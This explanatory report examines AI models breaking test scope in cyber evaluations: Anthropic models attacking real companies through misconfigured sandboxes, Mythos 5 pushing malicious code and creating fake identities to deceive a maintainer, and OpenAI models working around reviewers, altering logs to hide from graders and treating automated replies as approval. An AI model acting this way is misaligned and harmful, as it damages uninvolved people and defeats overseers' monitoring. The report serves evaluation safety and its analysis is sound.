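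An internal research model lost its practice target midway through its task when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model scanned roughly 9,000 targets looking for it and mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' practice targets. It broke into one real company's systems, then recognised the company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own access to its target. It tried to end the task, but an error in Anthropic's harness stopped it, and it tried seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it entered a third party's machine, collected credentials, changed settings and read personal information about one person. The incident required three faults at once, namely an open connection, an unreachable target and a failure in the mechanism for ending the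 task.

### How the models responded to signs of a real target

The models responded differently to evidence that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed the organisers had made it part of the exercise, and continued. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the certificates securing its connections and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica, and stopped only when it recognised a real company.

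In July, Anthropic saw a pattern consistent with more advanced models behaving better, since only the newest of the three models stopped. But it cautioned that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. That caution was necessary because the models had different tasks and saw different evidence.

Later experiments made the pattern look weaker still. When Anthropic reran the internal model from the point where it had stopped, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have stopped within another 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

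### Why a false statement removes a safeguard

When the network fails to contain a model, the model can still notice that it has reached a stranger's computer and leave. Falsely telling the model that it is offline weakens this last safeguard. A real target seems unlikely from the start, and the model can dismiss any evidence of one as part of a practice network. That explanation is plausible because people who build practice networks do fill them with realistic details.

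A small calculation shows how strong the second effect can be. Suppose the prompt leads a model to put the odds of a real target at 1 to 999. Each independent sign then multiplies those odds by

r = (chance of seeing the sign on the real internet) / (chance of seeing it in the exercise).

If r is 10, three signs bring the odds to about even. But a model that expects the exercise to imitate the internet almost perfectly might use an r of 1.1, and it would then need 73 signs to reach about the same odds.

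Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the results as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% over the period when it was debating whether the systems were real.

The false statement can't explain all of this. Anthropic also paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. By the time it published the package, that share had fallen to almost zero, although the original prompt had not changed. Something that built up during the run, probably the model's commitment to its plan, must have added to the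 prompt's effect.

Even a small chance of attacking someone's real systems should have been enough to make Mythos 5 stop. At one point in these follow-up tests, it estimated that chance at 5%. When the questioner asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% and continued.

The model's mistake can also mislead the software that monitors it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about half when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

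### An operational failure or a failure of judgement

Anthropic initially viewed the incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." The models had used an open path, had pursued no goal beyond the exercise and had, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's words, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to clarify that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape".

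The law firm Lowenstein warned against drawing too narrow a lesson from this account. It argued that organisations using AI agents should ask whether a system can do real damage when an assumed boundary is wrong, and whether anyone would find out in time. Other critics focused on the models' behaviour. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, identifies flawed reasoning and harmful actions as well as weak safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* locates the main problem in the evaluation supply chain, but describes Mythos 5 as acting on "a false premise it defended against contrary evidence."

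In September, Anthropic came much closer to agreeing with these critics. It admitted that its claims about what Claude believed, based on what Claude had written, were too strong. It now identifies two failures in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It still considers the open connection the immediate cause, and it found no sign that the models tried to hide their actions.

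The view changed largely because of experiments in which Anthropic altered a detail in a recorded transcript and had the model continue from there many times.

| Model | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real, just before it settled on its plan | It acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of reruns instead of 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before |
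| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet | It never went on by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish |
| Mythos 5 | Added a reminder that only named targets were in scope | It stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder came last, and in 40% if three turns followed it |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing a long-established business | It acted against the company in 67% of reruns instead of 69% |
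| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system refusing access | The rate fell to 23%, nearly all of it reading |
| Opus 4.7 | Added an operator's note prohibiting access | The rate fell to zero |
| Internal research model | Allowed it to end a broken task without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone |

These results count against the July diagnosis most clearly for Mythos 5, which wrote that the target might be real and carried on at the same rate. Opus 4.7 lacked information about permission. It had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of that made no difference, but a plain prohibition did. The operational explanation fits the early version of Opus 4.6 best, since it tried eight times to end the task, though it never addressed whether it was allowed to attack the machines it found.

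Anthropic also placed other models at the same decision points, with the same false statement in the prompt. At the point where Mythos 5 had decided to publish the package, it declined to continue in only about 23% of reruns, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always declined. The false statement therefore did not make publication inevitable. But Opus 5 almost never declined at the point where the internal research model had begun attacking its neighbours, so a model that resists one misleading situation may not resist another. These results are only a rough guide, because each rerun covered a single turn and started from another model's earlier actions.

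In a longer simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake, which was true. Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to real systems. Still, the result suggests that falsely telling newer models that everything is simulated would be dangerous. Anthropic has since made the scenario a standard part of its pre-release testing, and the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 has a section on publishing harmful content to public package registries, as Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes.

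Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic. The company has signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. METR's findings do not appear to be public yet. Two other METR publications about Anthropic are easy to mistake for those findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on that risk report. METR's report of 5 November concerns Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that it is separate from the investigation.

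### The same evaluator at other companies

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported on 7 August that models from Meta and OpenAI had also reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. The developers attributed this to a misconfiguration. Meta confirmed that its evaluator had made such an error with its model Muse Spark, according to EDRM (2026), an organisation for legal technology specialists. EDRM thinks the case belongs in the same category as Anthropic's but adds a caution about the sourcing. The OpenAI case appears to be separate from the Hugging Face incident, which began in OpenAI's own research environment.

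The OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, also traces the cases at all three developers to a misconfigured test environment at Irregular. An AI system wrote the summary, so the entry adds little independent confirmation.

Irregular told Axios that it was still investigating the Anthropic cases and appreciated that company's "collaboration and transparency". In its later statement to Semafor, it stressed that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were no "current open issues". The first point agrees with Anthropic's finding that its models used an open path and basic techniques. The second describes the systems in August and did not establish what had happened in earlier runs. Anthropic found its January incident later in August.

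A shared evaluator, like a shared configuration service, can cause several developers to fail together. One wrong assumption about the practice network can affect them all, even if they believe their arrangements are separate. A developer that learns of such an error therefore has good reason to warn the evaluator's other customers, or to make sure the evaluator has warned them.

### Fixing the statement, the names and the network

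By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed cyber evaluations, both its own and those run by outside partners. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of practices. One is to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid claims such as "You do not have internet access".

Prompts must also name the permitted targets and actions. Opus 4.7's behaviour depended on information about what was permitted, which such a prompt would have supplied. A later test called Siren supports this approach. Anthropic ran its models on routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, and Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) reports that stating the rules of the environment reduced attempts to go beyond it. But the reminder to Mythos 5 lost more than half its effect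 within three turns, so a single line at the start of a 30-hour run may not be enough. An evaluator could have the harness repeat the scope at intervals and offer the model a working way to end a broken task.

Evaluators can easily avoid a clash of names like the one in the Opus 4.7 incident by giving a fictional company a web address ending in .test, .example or .invalid. Internet standards reserve these endings, so nobody can register such an address, and a model that looks for it on the public internet will find nothing. But the address also reveals that the company is invented, which may change how the model behaves. An evaluator that wants a realistic address can buy one and make sure that it leads nowhere outside the exercise.

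Standards also reserve blocks of numerical addresses. Some are only for documentation, such as 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255, and others are for private networks, such as all addresses beginning with 10. Private addresses suit working practice machines. The addresses near the internal research model's target belonged to unrelated companies, so a search of nearby addresses led to those companies. On an isolated private network, the nearby addresses would have belonged to practice machines too. Package names need similar care, and the evaluator could have supplied the missing package from a registry inside the exercise.

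None of this replaces a check of the actual connections, which Anthropic now requires before every evaluation. In the incidents, the internal research model could reach the internet only through its practice targets, which were online, so a test from the model's own machine could have missed the connection. The evaluator therefore has to test from every machine in the exercise, with any credentials that the scenario contains. It should also confirm that the target will stay up for as long as the run can last. If both companies review the results together, neither has to rely on its own understanding of what the other has built.

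The two companies can record who is responsible for each of these tasks before the test starts. Under Anthropic's practices, the partner does most of the work, although Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. One possible division is below.

| Duty | Who could hold it | What went wrong in the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Write the prompt and the list of targets | Developer, after the evaluator confirms the addresses | The prompts contained a false claim and no list |
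| Configure the network and record every connection | Evaluator | Neither company knew about the live connection |
| Check the connections before each run | Evaluator, with the developer approving the result | Nobody had carefully validated the routes to the internet |
| Keep the target running | Evaluator | One target shut down after 24 hours |
| Make sure the model can end the task | Whoever supplies the harness | The exit command failed in January |
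| Watch the run and stop it if necessary | A named person on duty | Runs continued for hours after the model had left the exercise |
| Notify outsiders whose systems the model has entered | Developer, with records from the evaluator | Some organisations learned of the activity months later |

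## Should a test ever be connected to the real internet?

Irregular's practice machines were online by mistake, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used to connect its cybersecurity tests to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes this as common practice in the field. In late July, models in one of those tests used the connection to target real people. After its own incidents, Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access adds to pre-release tests against the risks.

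### What evaluators gain from live access

Some tasks depend on the real internet. A model that will research current events or book travel has to handle pages that change, sites that fail and search results that nobody prepared, and a closed test can measure only part of how well it does so.

A closed test can also understate what a model can do, because a model that fails may only have lacked a tool. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats the abilities a model demonstrates as a lower bound on what it can do. A developer that underestimates a model's hacking ability could make its safeguards too weak. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. Practice networks can also make a model look too capable, since they often have no staff watching for intruders,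 but internet access doesn't fix that.

The third argument is that a model may behave differently if it notices that its setting is artificial. In later replays of the July incident, newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the difference. If awareness explains it, closed tests make these models look safer than they are.

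Live access doesn't reliably solve this problem, because a model can doubt a real connection too. According to Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet*, Mythos 5 at first wrote that the entire internet might be simulated and only later concluded that the code-hosting site GitHub was probably real.

Simulations can also bring out the behaviour that evaluators want to study. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the July test in simulated copies. Mythos 5 attacked frequently, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence, because the model may be behaving well only because it suspects a test. This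 limits what closed testing can show, but it is a poor reason to expose people outside the test to a model that has already behaved badly in a simulation.

### What live access puts at risk

Evaluators test a new model because they don't know what it can do, so they can't know what it could do with an internet connection. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its own results had given it some warning. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

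Anthropic says the safeguards it leaves out of capability tests would have blocked the behaviour in the incidents it disclosed in July. An evaluator who turns off these safeguards and also connects the test to the internet removes two barriers.

The people at the other end of the connection have not agreed to take part in the test. The software maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive in July had not agreed, unlike the student in METR's phishing task. An evaluator can accept risks to its own systems but has no right to accept them for people who have not consented.

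Live internet access can even spoil the measurement. In July, one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left, so their runs were no longer independent attempts at the task.

### The runs of 25 to 28 July 2026

AISI was comparing an existing cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with a new one. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers off. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. The table combines AISI's counts with Anthropic's count of nine affected Mythos 5 runs, from *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

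| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

About one in five Mythos 5 runs went beyond the test. None of the other five models' runs did, but those models averaged fewer than nine runs each, so this is weak evidence about any one of them. A model that misbehaved in a fifth of its runs would still have about a 13% chance of nine clean ones. Later replays suggest that the choice of model made a large difference. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted the test from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of reruns, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

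A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions as part of one sustained effort. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people and left instructions where it thought other AI systems might carry them out.

The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were less serious. OpenAI (2026) says the model used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the setup did not work.

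AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects. Herald Business reports that malicious code written by the agents ran in at least 53 GitHub repositories. AISI also concedes that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on people being alert.

The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. Their prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but the agents had an open internet connection, and the prompt did not mention most of the systems they could reach through it. It also did not explain how they could and could not use the internet, and AISI had not specifically told them to avoid deceiving people. AISI says it was previously unclear whether models with alignment training needed such instructions.

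In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as solvable only by going out of scope. According to the security company NeuralTrust, however, both ranges could be solved without the open internet. The error only partly explains why agents went out of scope, because agents in some other runs had the instructions they needed and still did so.

It is hard to tell how much a clearer prompt would have helped. The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes replays in which AISI added that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, and Mythos 5 attacked as often as before. The added statement did not forbid the attacks, so an explicit ban might have worked better.

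AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could resume most testing after making three changes:

- It tightened its controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test instead of granting by default.
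- It introduced monitoring that watches an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the scope.
- It reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments. This was to include checks that the agent can solve the task by the intended route.

Later that month, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected". This is a sensible standard, and an open connection with a better prompt would not meet it.

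### Five ways to supply the outside world

Evaluators have several options between no connection and an open one. The ratings below are judgements, and they apply only if the evaluator has built the option correctly.

| Option | Realism | Cost | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed network | Low for tasks that need outside material | Low, though someone has to install the tools beforehand | Lowest |
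| Recorded copy of the web | Good for searching and reading, poor for anything interactive | Moderate, with regular updates | Low if nothing is fetched live |
| Simulated registries and services | Fairly good, including for actions that affect others | High | Low |
| Short list of live sites | High on those sites | Low to set up, higher with monitoring | Moderate, and high if the model can post |
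| Live access, with a person approving each outward action | High, apart from the delays | Very high in long runs | Depends on the reviewer |

In a fully closed network, the evaluator has to guess which tools the model will try to use. The evaluator can log failed downloads, add the reasonable ones to the network and rerun the test. This takes longer than opening the internet, but it meets the need for which AISI originally granted access.

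OpenAI now gives its agents a recorded copy of the web. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of indexed and stored pages, and reports that OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". Using a recording also gives every model the same pages, which makes results easier to compare. But a recorded copy can't process an order or show a page that nobody saved.

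Even a closed environment may keep some outside connections. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, OpenAI considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing processes need outside access. The evaluator has to make sure the agent can't use those connections. The same article reports that Anthropic has also switched off live web access for its internal evaluations.

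Simulated services let a model act on others without affecting real people. For example, an evaluator could build a practice code-hosting site with software playing the maintainers. Convincing simulations are expensive to build, but AISI's replays show that they can reveal how a model treats people who stand between it and its goal.

Limiting the model to a short list of live sites is cheaper, but AISI's most serious case took place on GitHub, which many programming tasks would need on their list. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its testing agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services that gave them limited internet access. A short list suits tasks where the model reads from sites on which it has no account and can't post.

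Human approval works best in short tests. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its practice target. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take 15 hours, and reviewing 122 such runs would take about 46 working weeks. The review would take less time in practice because reviewers need to check only outward actions. But they also need to understand the actions' combined effect, because opening an account and posting a friendly comment can each look harmless on its own.

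### A rule for choosing

An evaluator can start with the most closed option that answers the test's question. If the task only requires reading outside material, a recorded copy will usually do. If the model has to change something outside, simulated services are the next choice. Live access is worth considering only when neither would answer the question, and it should then depend on three conditions:

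1. **Ability:** The model has failed, in closed tests, at the kinds of attack it could carry out through the connection. A model that nobody has tested counts as capable.
2. **Safeguards:** The classifiers used at release are on, and a live monitor can stop the run.
3. **Reversibility:** The evaluator can undo anything the connection allows, without a stranger's help. A message that someone has already read doesn't qualify.

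If all three conditions hold, the evaluator can use a short list of live sites. If one fails, a person should also approve each outward action. If the failed condition is reversibility, everyone affected should also have agreed beforehand. If two or more fail, the test should have no live access.

Drawing the line at two failures is a judgement. A careful reviewer can probably make up for one missing protection, but if the model is highly capable and there are no classifiers, the reviewer would have to recognise every step of an expert attack, possibly late in a long shift.

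The first condition is the least certain, because a model may fail a closed test even though it has the ability being tested. Evaluators therefore need to leave a safety margin and test again when they get a new snapshot of the model or better tools.

Instructions in the prompt don't count as a safeguard under this rule. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, also cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It advises organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its network access, and to test their emergency shutdown procedures. A developer and an outside evaluator could write the rule into their agreement. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards in outside tests.

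An evaluator can test how well a highly capable model answers questions from public web pages by using a recorded copy, without giving the model live access. Testing how it handles prices that change by the minute does require live access. The classifiers can stay on, and the evaluator can limit the model to reading a few sites without using accounts or forms. The test then fails only the ability condition, because the model is highly capable, so a person approves each page request. Approving 60 requests at 10 seconds each takes 10 minutes. A much weaker model could read the listed sites without approval. If the task includes buying a ticket, the evaluator can build a simulated shop, since a real seller might have to deal with a false order.

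AISI's July cyberattack exercise fails all three conditions. Mythos 5 was either highly capable or untested, the classifiers were off, and nobody could undo an attempt to deceive a real person. Under the rule, the agents would have had no live internet access. AISI could have supplied tools from an internal store with no outside connection, and simulated GitHub if it wanted to see whether agents would attack the software supply chain. An evaluator who needs to know how a model performs against alert defenders can hire people to defend the practice network. This would probably cost far more than an internet connection, but everyone the model attacked would have agreed to it.

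## Can a model be relied on to keep a limit it could break?

Most customers and staff need an agent that can reach something outside its sandbox. Once a developer gives an agent that access, how the agent uses it depends largely on its training and instructions. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection in large-scale use, and monitoring as an additional layer. Tests published in September 2026 give some idea of how well this works, especially for GPT-6 Astra, but their results conflict.

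### Training a model to stay within scope

Training that scores only the final answer can reward a forbidden shortcut, as OpenAI found in its own runs. A developer can have a grader, usually another model, also check how the model reached its answer and mark it down for going out of scope. OpenAI says Astra's training penalised cheating and unauthorised actions when they occurred. It lists more careful and consistent grading among the changes behind Astra's better behaviour.

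The grader needs a clear definition of cheating, which can be hard to write. According to OpenAI, most of the cheating in the runs behind the Hugging Face incident involved finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. A programmer who looks for an existing solution is often doing a good job, so the grader needs to be told whether the task allowed it.

The grader also needs a record that the model can't change. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs so that automated graders wouldn't see how they got an answer. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read.

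A model must also learn who is allowed to widen its scope. Web pages and tool results can contain instructions planted by strangers, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that writes such instructions, while requiring the models to complete their legitimate tasks. In OpenAI's own tests, resistance to these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer.

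Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, got a more worrying result when it allowed repeated attempts. It estimated that attackers given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent that works for hours may read many hostile pages, so the figure for repeated attempts is probably the better guide to long tasks.

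Instructions can also come from other agents. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task and a simulated message board full of improper requests, such as requests to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol engaged with the board in 84% of samples and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the comparison between the models is more useful than the rates.

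### Why impossible tasks put pressure on a limit

The tests behind the Hugging Face incident used ExploitGym, an academic benchmark in which a model must develop working attacks on vulnerable software. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.

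Some of this difference may arise because agents work longer on hard tasks, which gives them more opportunity to explore their surroundings. OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part in the message board. But a task that can't be solved also changes which actions are worth trying.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Let p be the chance of solving the task within the limits, and q the chance of getting the answer by a forbidden route. If the grader checks only the answer, the forbidden route has the higher expected score whenever q is greater than p. A forbidden route that works 5% of the time is a poor choice when p is 0.6, but it is the best option when the task is impossible within the limits and p is 0. Training strengthens whatever has scored well, so this matters even if the model never makes the calculation.

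A developer can offer a permitted exit by giving a score of h to a model that reports the problem and stops. Stopping then scores higher on average than the forbidden route if h is greater than q, but it also scores higher than an honest attempt on any task where p is less than h. With h = 0.2, a model would learn to give up on tasks it had a 10% chance of solving. The grader can reduce this problem by giving credit only for correct reports, for example if the missing file really is out of reach.

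A penalty for breaking the limit doesn't encourage giving up in the same way. If the grader catches the forbidden route with probability d, withholds the score and deducts k, the expected score of that route becomes

(1 − d)q − dk.

With q = 0.3 and k = 1, the route stops scoring better than an honest failure once the grader catches more than about 23% of cases. If the grader catches only 10%, the route's expected score is still 0.17, so training would continue to favour it. A developer therefore needs a reliable grader, and also an exit, because a penalty alone gives the model no good way to finish a broken task.

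A model brings its habits from training into a test, even when the test has no effect on training. Giving the model a way to end the task helps during tests too, as it did when Anthropic let its internal research model end a broken task without penalty.

Removing every unsolved task would also reduce the pressure, but evaluators would lose the tasks most likely to reveal a new ability. OpenAI later tested Astra on some of the hardest ExploitGym problems, and Astra captured the flag legitimately in 1.3% of attempts. Evaluators can keep such tasks if they allow the model to stop and give it at least as high a score for stopping as for failing.

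### How much instructions help

In OpenAI's preliminary ExploitGym experiments, attempts to compromise out-of-scope infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when the model ran with a released product's harness and system prompt. The baseline used the lighter, more generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models. If a model made such attempts in 55% of baseline runs, it would make them in fewer than about one run in 180 with the product setup.

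OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much the wording contributed. It still suggests that a developer could make many tests safer with little effort by keeping the product's instructions about scope. But these instructions may also make the model more cautious about the attacks it is supposed to attempt, which would lower its measured ability.

AISI ran a simulated cyber test of Astra in which it changed only how the prompt described the scope. According to OpenAI's summary of the results, Astra attacked targets on the simulated internet in 60 of 499 samples when the prompt did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the prompt ruled it out more explicitly. This thirtyfold reduction is good evidence that writing limits clearly helps. But at a rate of 0.4%, a developer running 10,000 such tests would still expect attacks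 in about 40 of them.

Prompts against such actions did not always work in Anthropic's experiments either. A reminder about scope soon lost much of its effect on Mythos 5.

Instructions may add less when a model's training already teaches the same behaviour. OpenAI tested its models in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, then added a policy that lists when the model must ask the user for approval. The rate of harmful or unauthorised outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. OpenAI had trained Astra to follow such a policy, and much of that behaviour may have carried over to tasks without the policy. Preventing the remaining 3% would need some other remedy.

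### Decoys, refusals and replays

OpenAI designed several tests to see whether Astra would respect limits without the safeguards of the released product.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy targets | A substantial attack on planted infrastructure outside the task | 55.4% | None |
| Refused action | Retrying a blocked action or getting around the reviewer | 5% | None |
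| Warnings | Working around a barrier such as an access error | 64% | 19% |
| Replay of internal coding tasks | A flag for serious misaligned behaviour | 0.135% | 0.063% |

For the decoy test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and hid a second flag in a service near the practice target. The model could reach this flag by attacking the service, which was easier than solving the assigned task but still took substantial effort. Sol did so in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, according to the system card of 3 September. OpenAI's post of 1 September gives 56%. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for what appears to be the same test, perhaps at a different setting. According to all three sources, Astra never attacked the decoys.

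OpenAI built this test after the Hugging Face incident and says it did not create training tasks to match it. Astra's result is therefore some evidence that general training against cheating carries over to a new situation. But the test contained only two kinds of planted service, and OpenAI acknowledges that it provides little evidence about other tasks.

The refused-action test starts just after Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky commands, has blocked one. The block comes with an instruction not to try anything substantially similar, but the agent may stop or look for a safer alternative. Most of Sol's failures were repeated attempts at similar commands, but in 0.3% of cases it exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer. Astra did not repeat similar commands or exploit gaps in the reviewer.

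In the warnings test, the barrier comes from the environment rather than a reviewer. Astra worked around it in nearly a fifth of runs. OpenAI wrote both tests after Astra's training ended. An access error can mean that someone has forbidden an action or just that a setting is wrong, so a model may treat it as a fault to fix. The situations were mostly low-stakes, but the result matters for limits on contact because an agent often sees a network rule only as an error message. A developer could have that message explain why access was refused and how to request it.

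The replay covered a wider range of work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes past conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write another. For coding agents, another model imitates the tools, using the old files and recorded tool results, so the new agent can't affect live systems.

In the replay of 54,218 staff tasks for Astra, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. In one flagged case, a user asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra changed a script that allowed only approved code to go live. Astra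 had fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

At Astra's rate, a company that ran 10,000 similar tasks a day would see about six serious flags daily. The real number of problems could be higher. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts, so some of the apparent improvement may come from problems the monitor missed.

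Replays have other limits. OpenAI's forecasts for ordinary conversations were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, and some were off by much more. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than about once in 200,000 messages. The replay covers only the last response to a user, so it would probably miss an agent that drifts out of scope over many exchanges.

### The AI Security Institute's simulation

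On 28 September, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published a less favourable result from its simulations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, both earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target will later install. AISI tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off.

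AISI based the test on real cases from the summer. It gave Astra a difficult cyber challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, in an environment where internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool result, so Astra could not reach any real system. Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing accurate security reviews. It also delivered malicious code to simulated open-source projects.

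The 29.2% is much higher than the rate in the results OpenAI had published earlier in the month, which was 60 cases in 499 samples (12%). AISI may have changed the scenarios or how it counted attacks between the two sets of results. The later figure is best for comparing models within the same test, and the earlier one for comparing the two versions of the scope.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. In the earlier results, Astra tried to ask in 81% of cases and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages, even when it had identified them as automated in its reasoning. Asking first is an improvement, but it offers no protection if the model can treat a vague automated reply as consent. A harness that can't supply a real decision should refuse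 permission.

### Why the results differ

Sol behaved much worse than Astra around OpenAI's decoys but better in AISI's simulation, so the tests measure more than a general tendency to break rules. The decoy test offered a shortcut through nearby infrastructure, which resembles cheating that OpenAI penalises in training. The simulation offered a long route through outside software projects and the people who run them. Training may have taught Astra to avoid the shortcut much more reliably than the long route.

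Skill probably explains some of the gap as well. A model has to complete many steps to finish a supply-chain attack, and Astra is considerably better at cyber tasks than Sol. The number of completed attacks depends on both how often a model tries and how often it succeeds. Skill is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because AISI found that Astra also carried out unauthorised attack activity more often overall.

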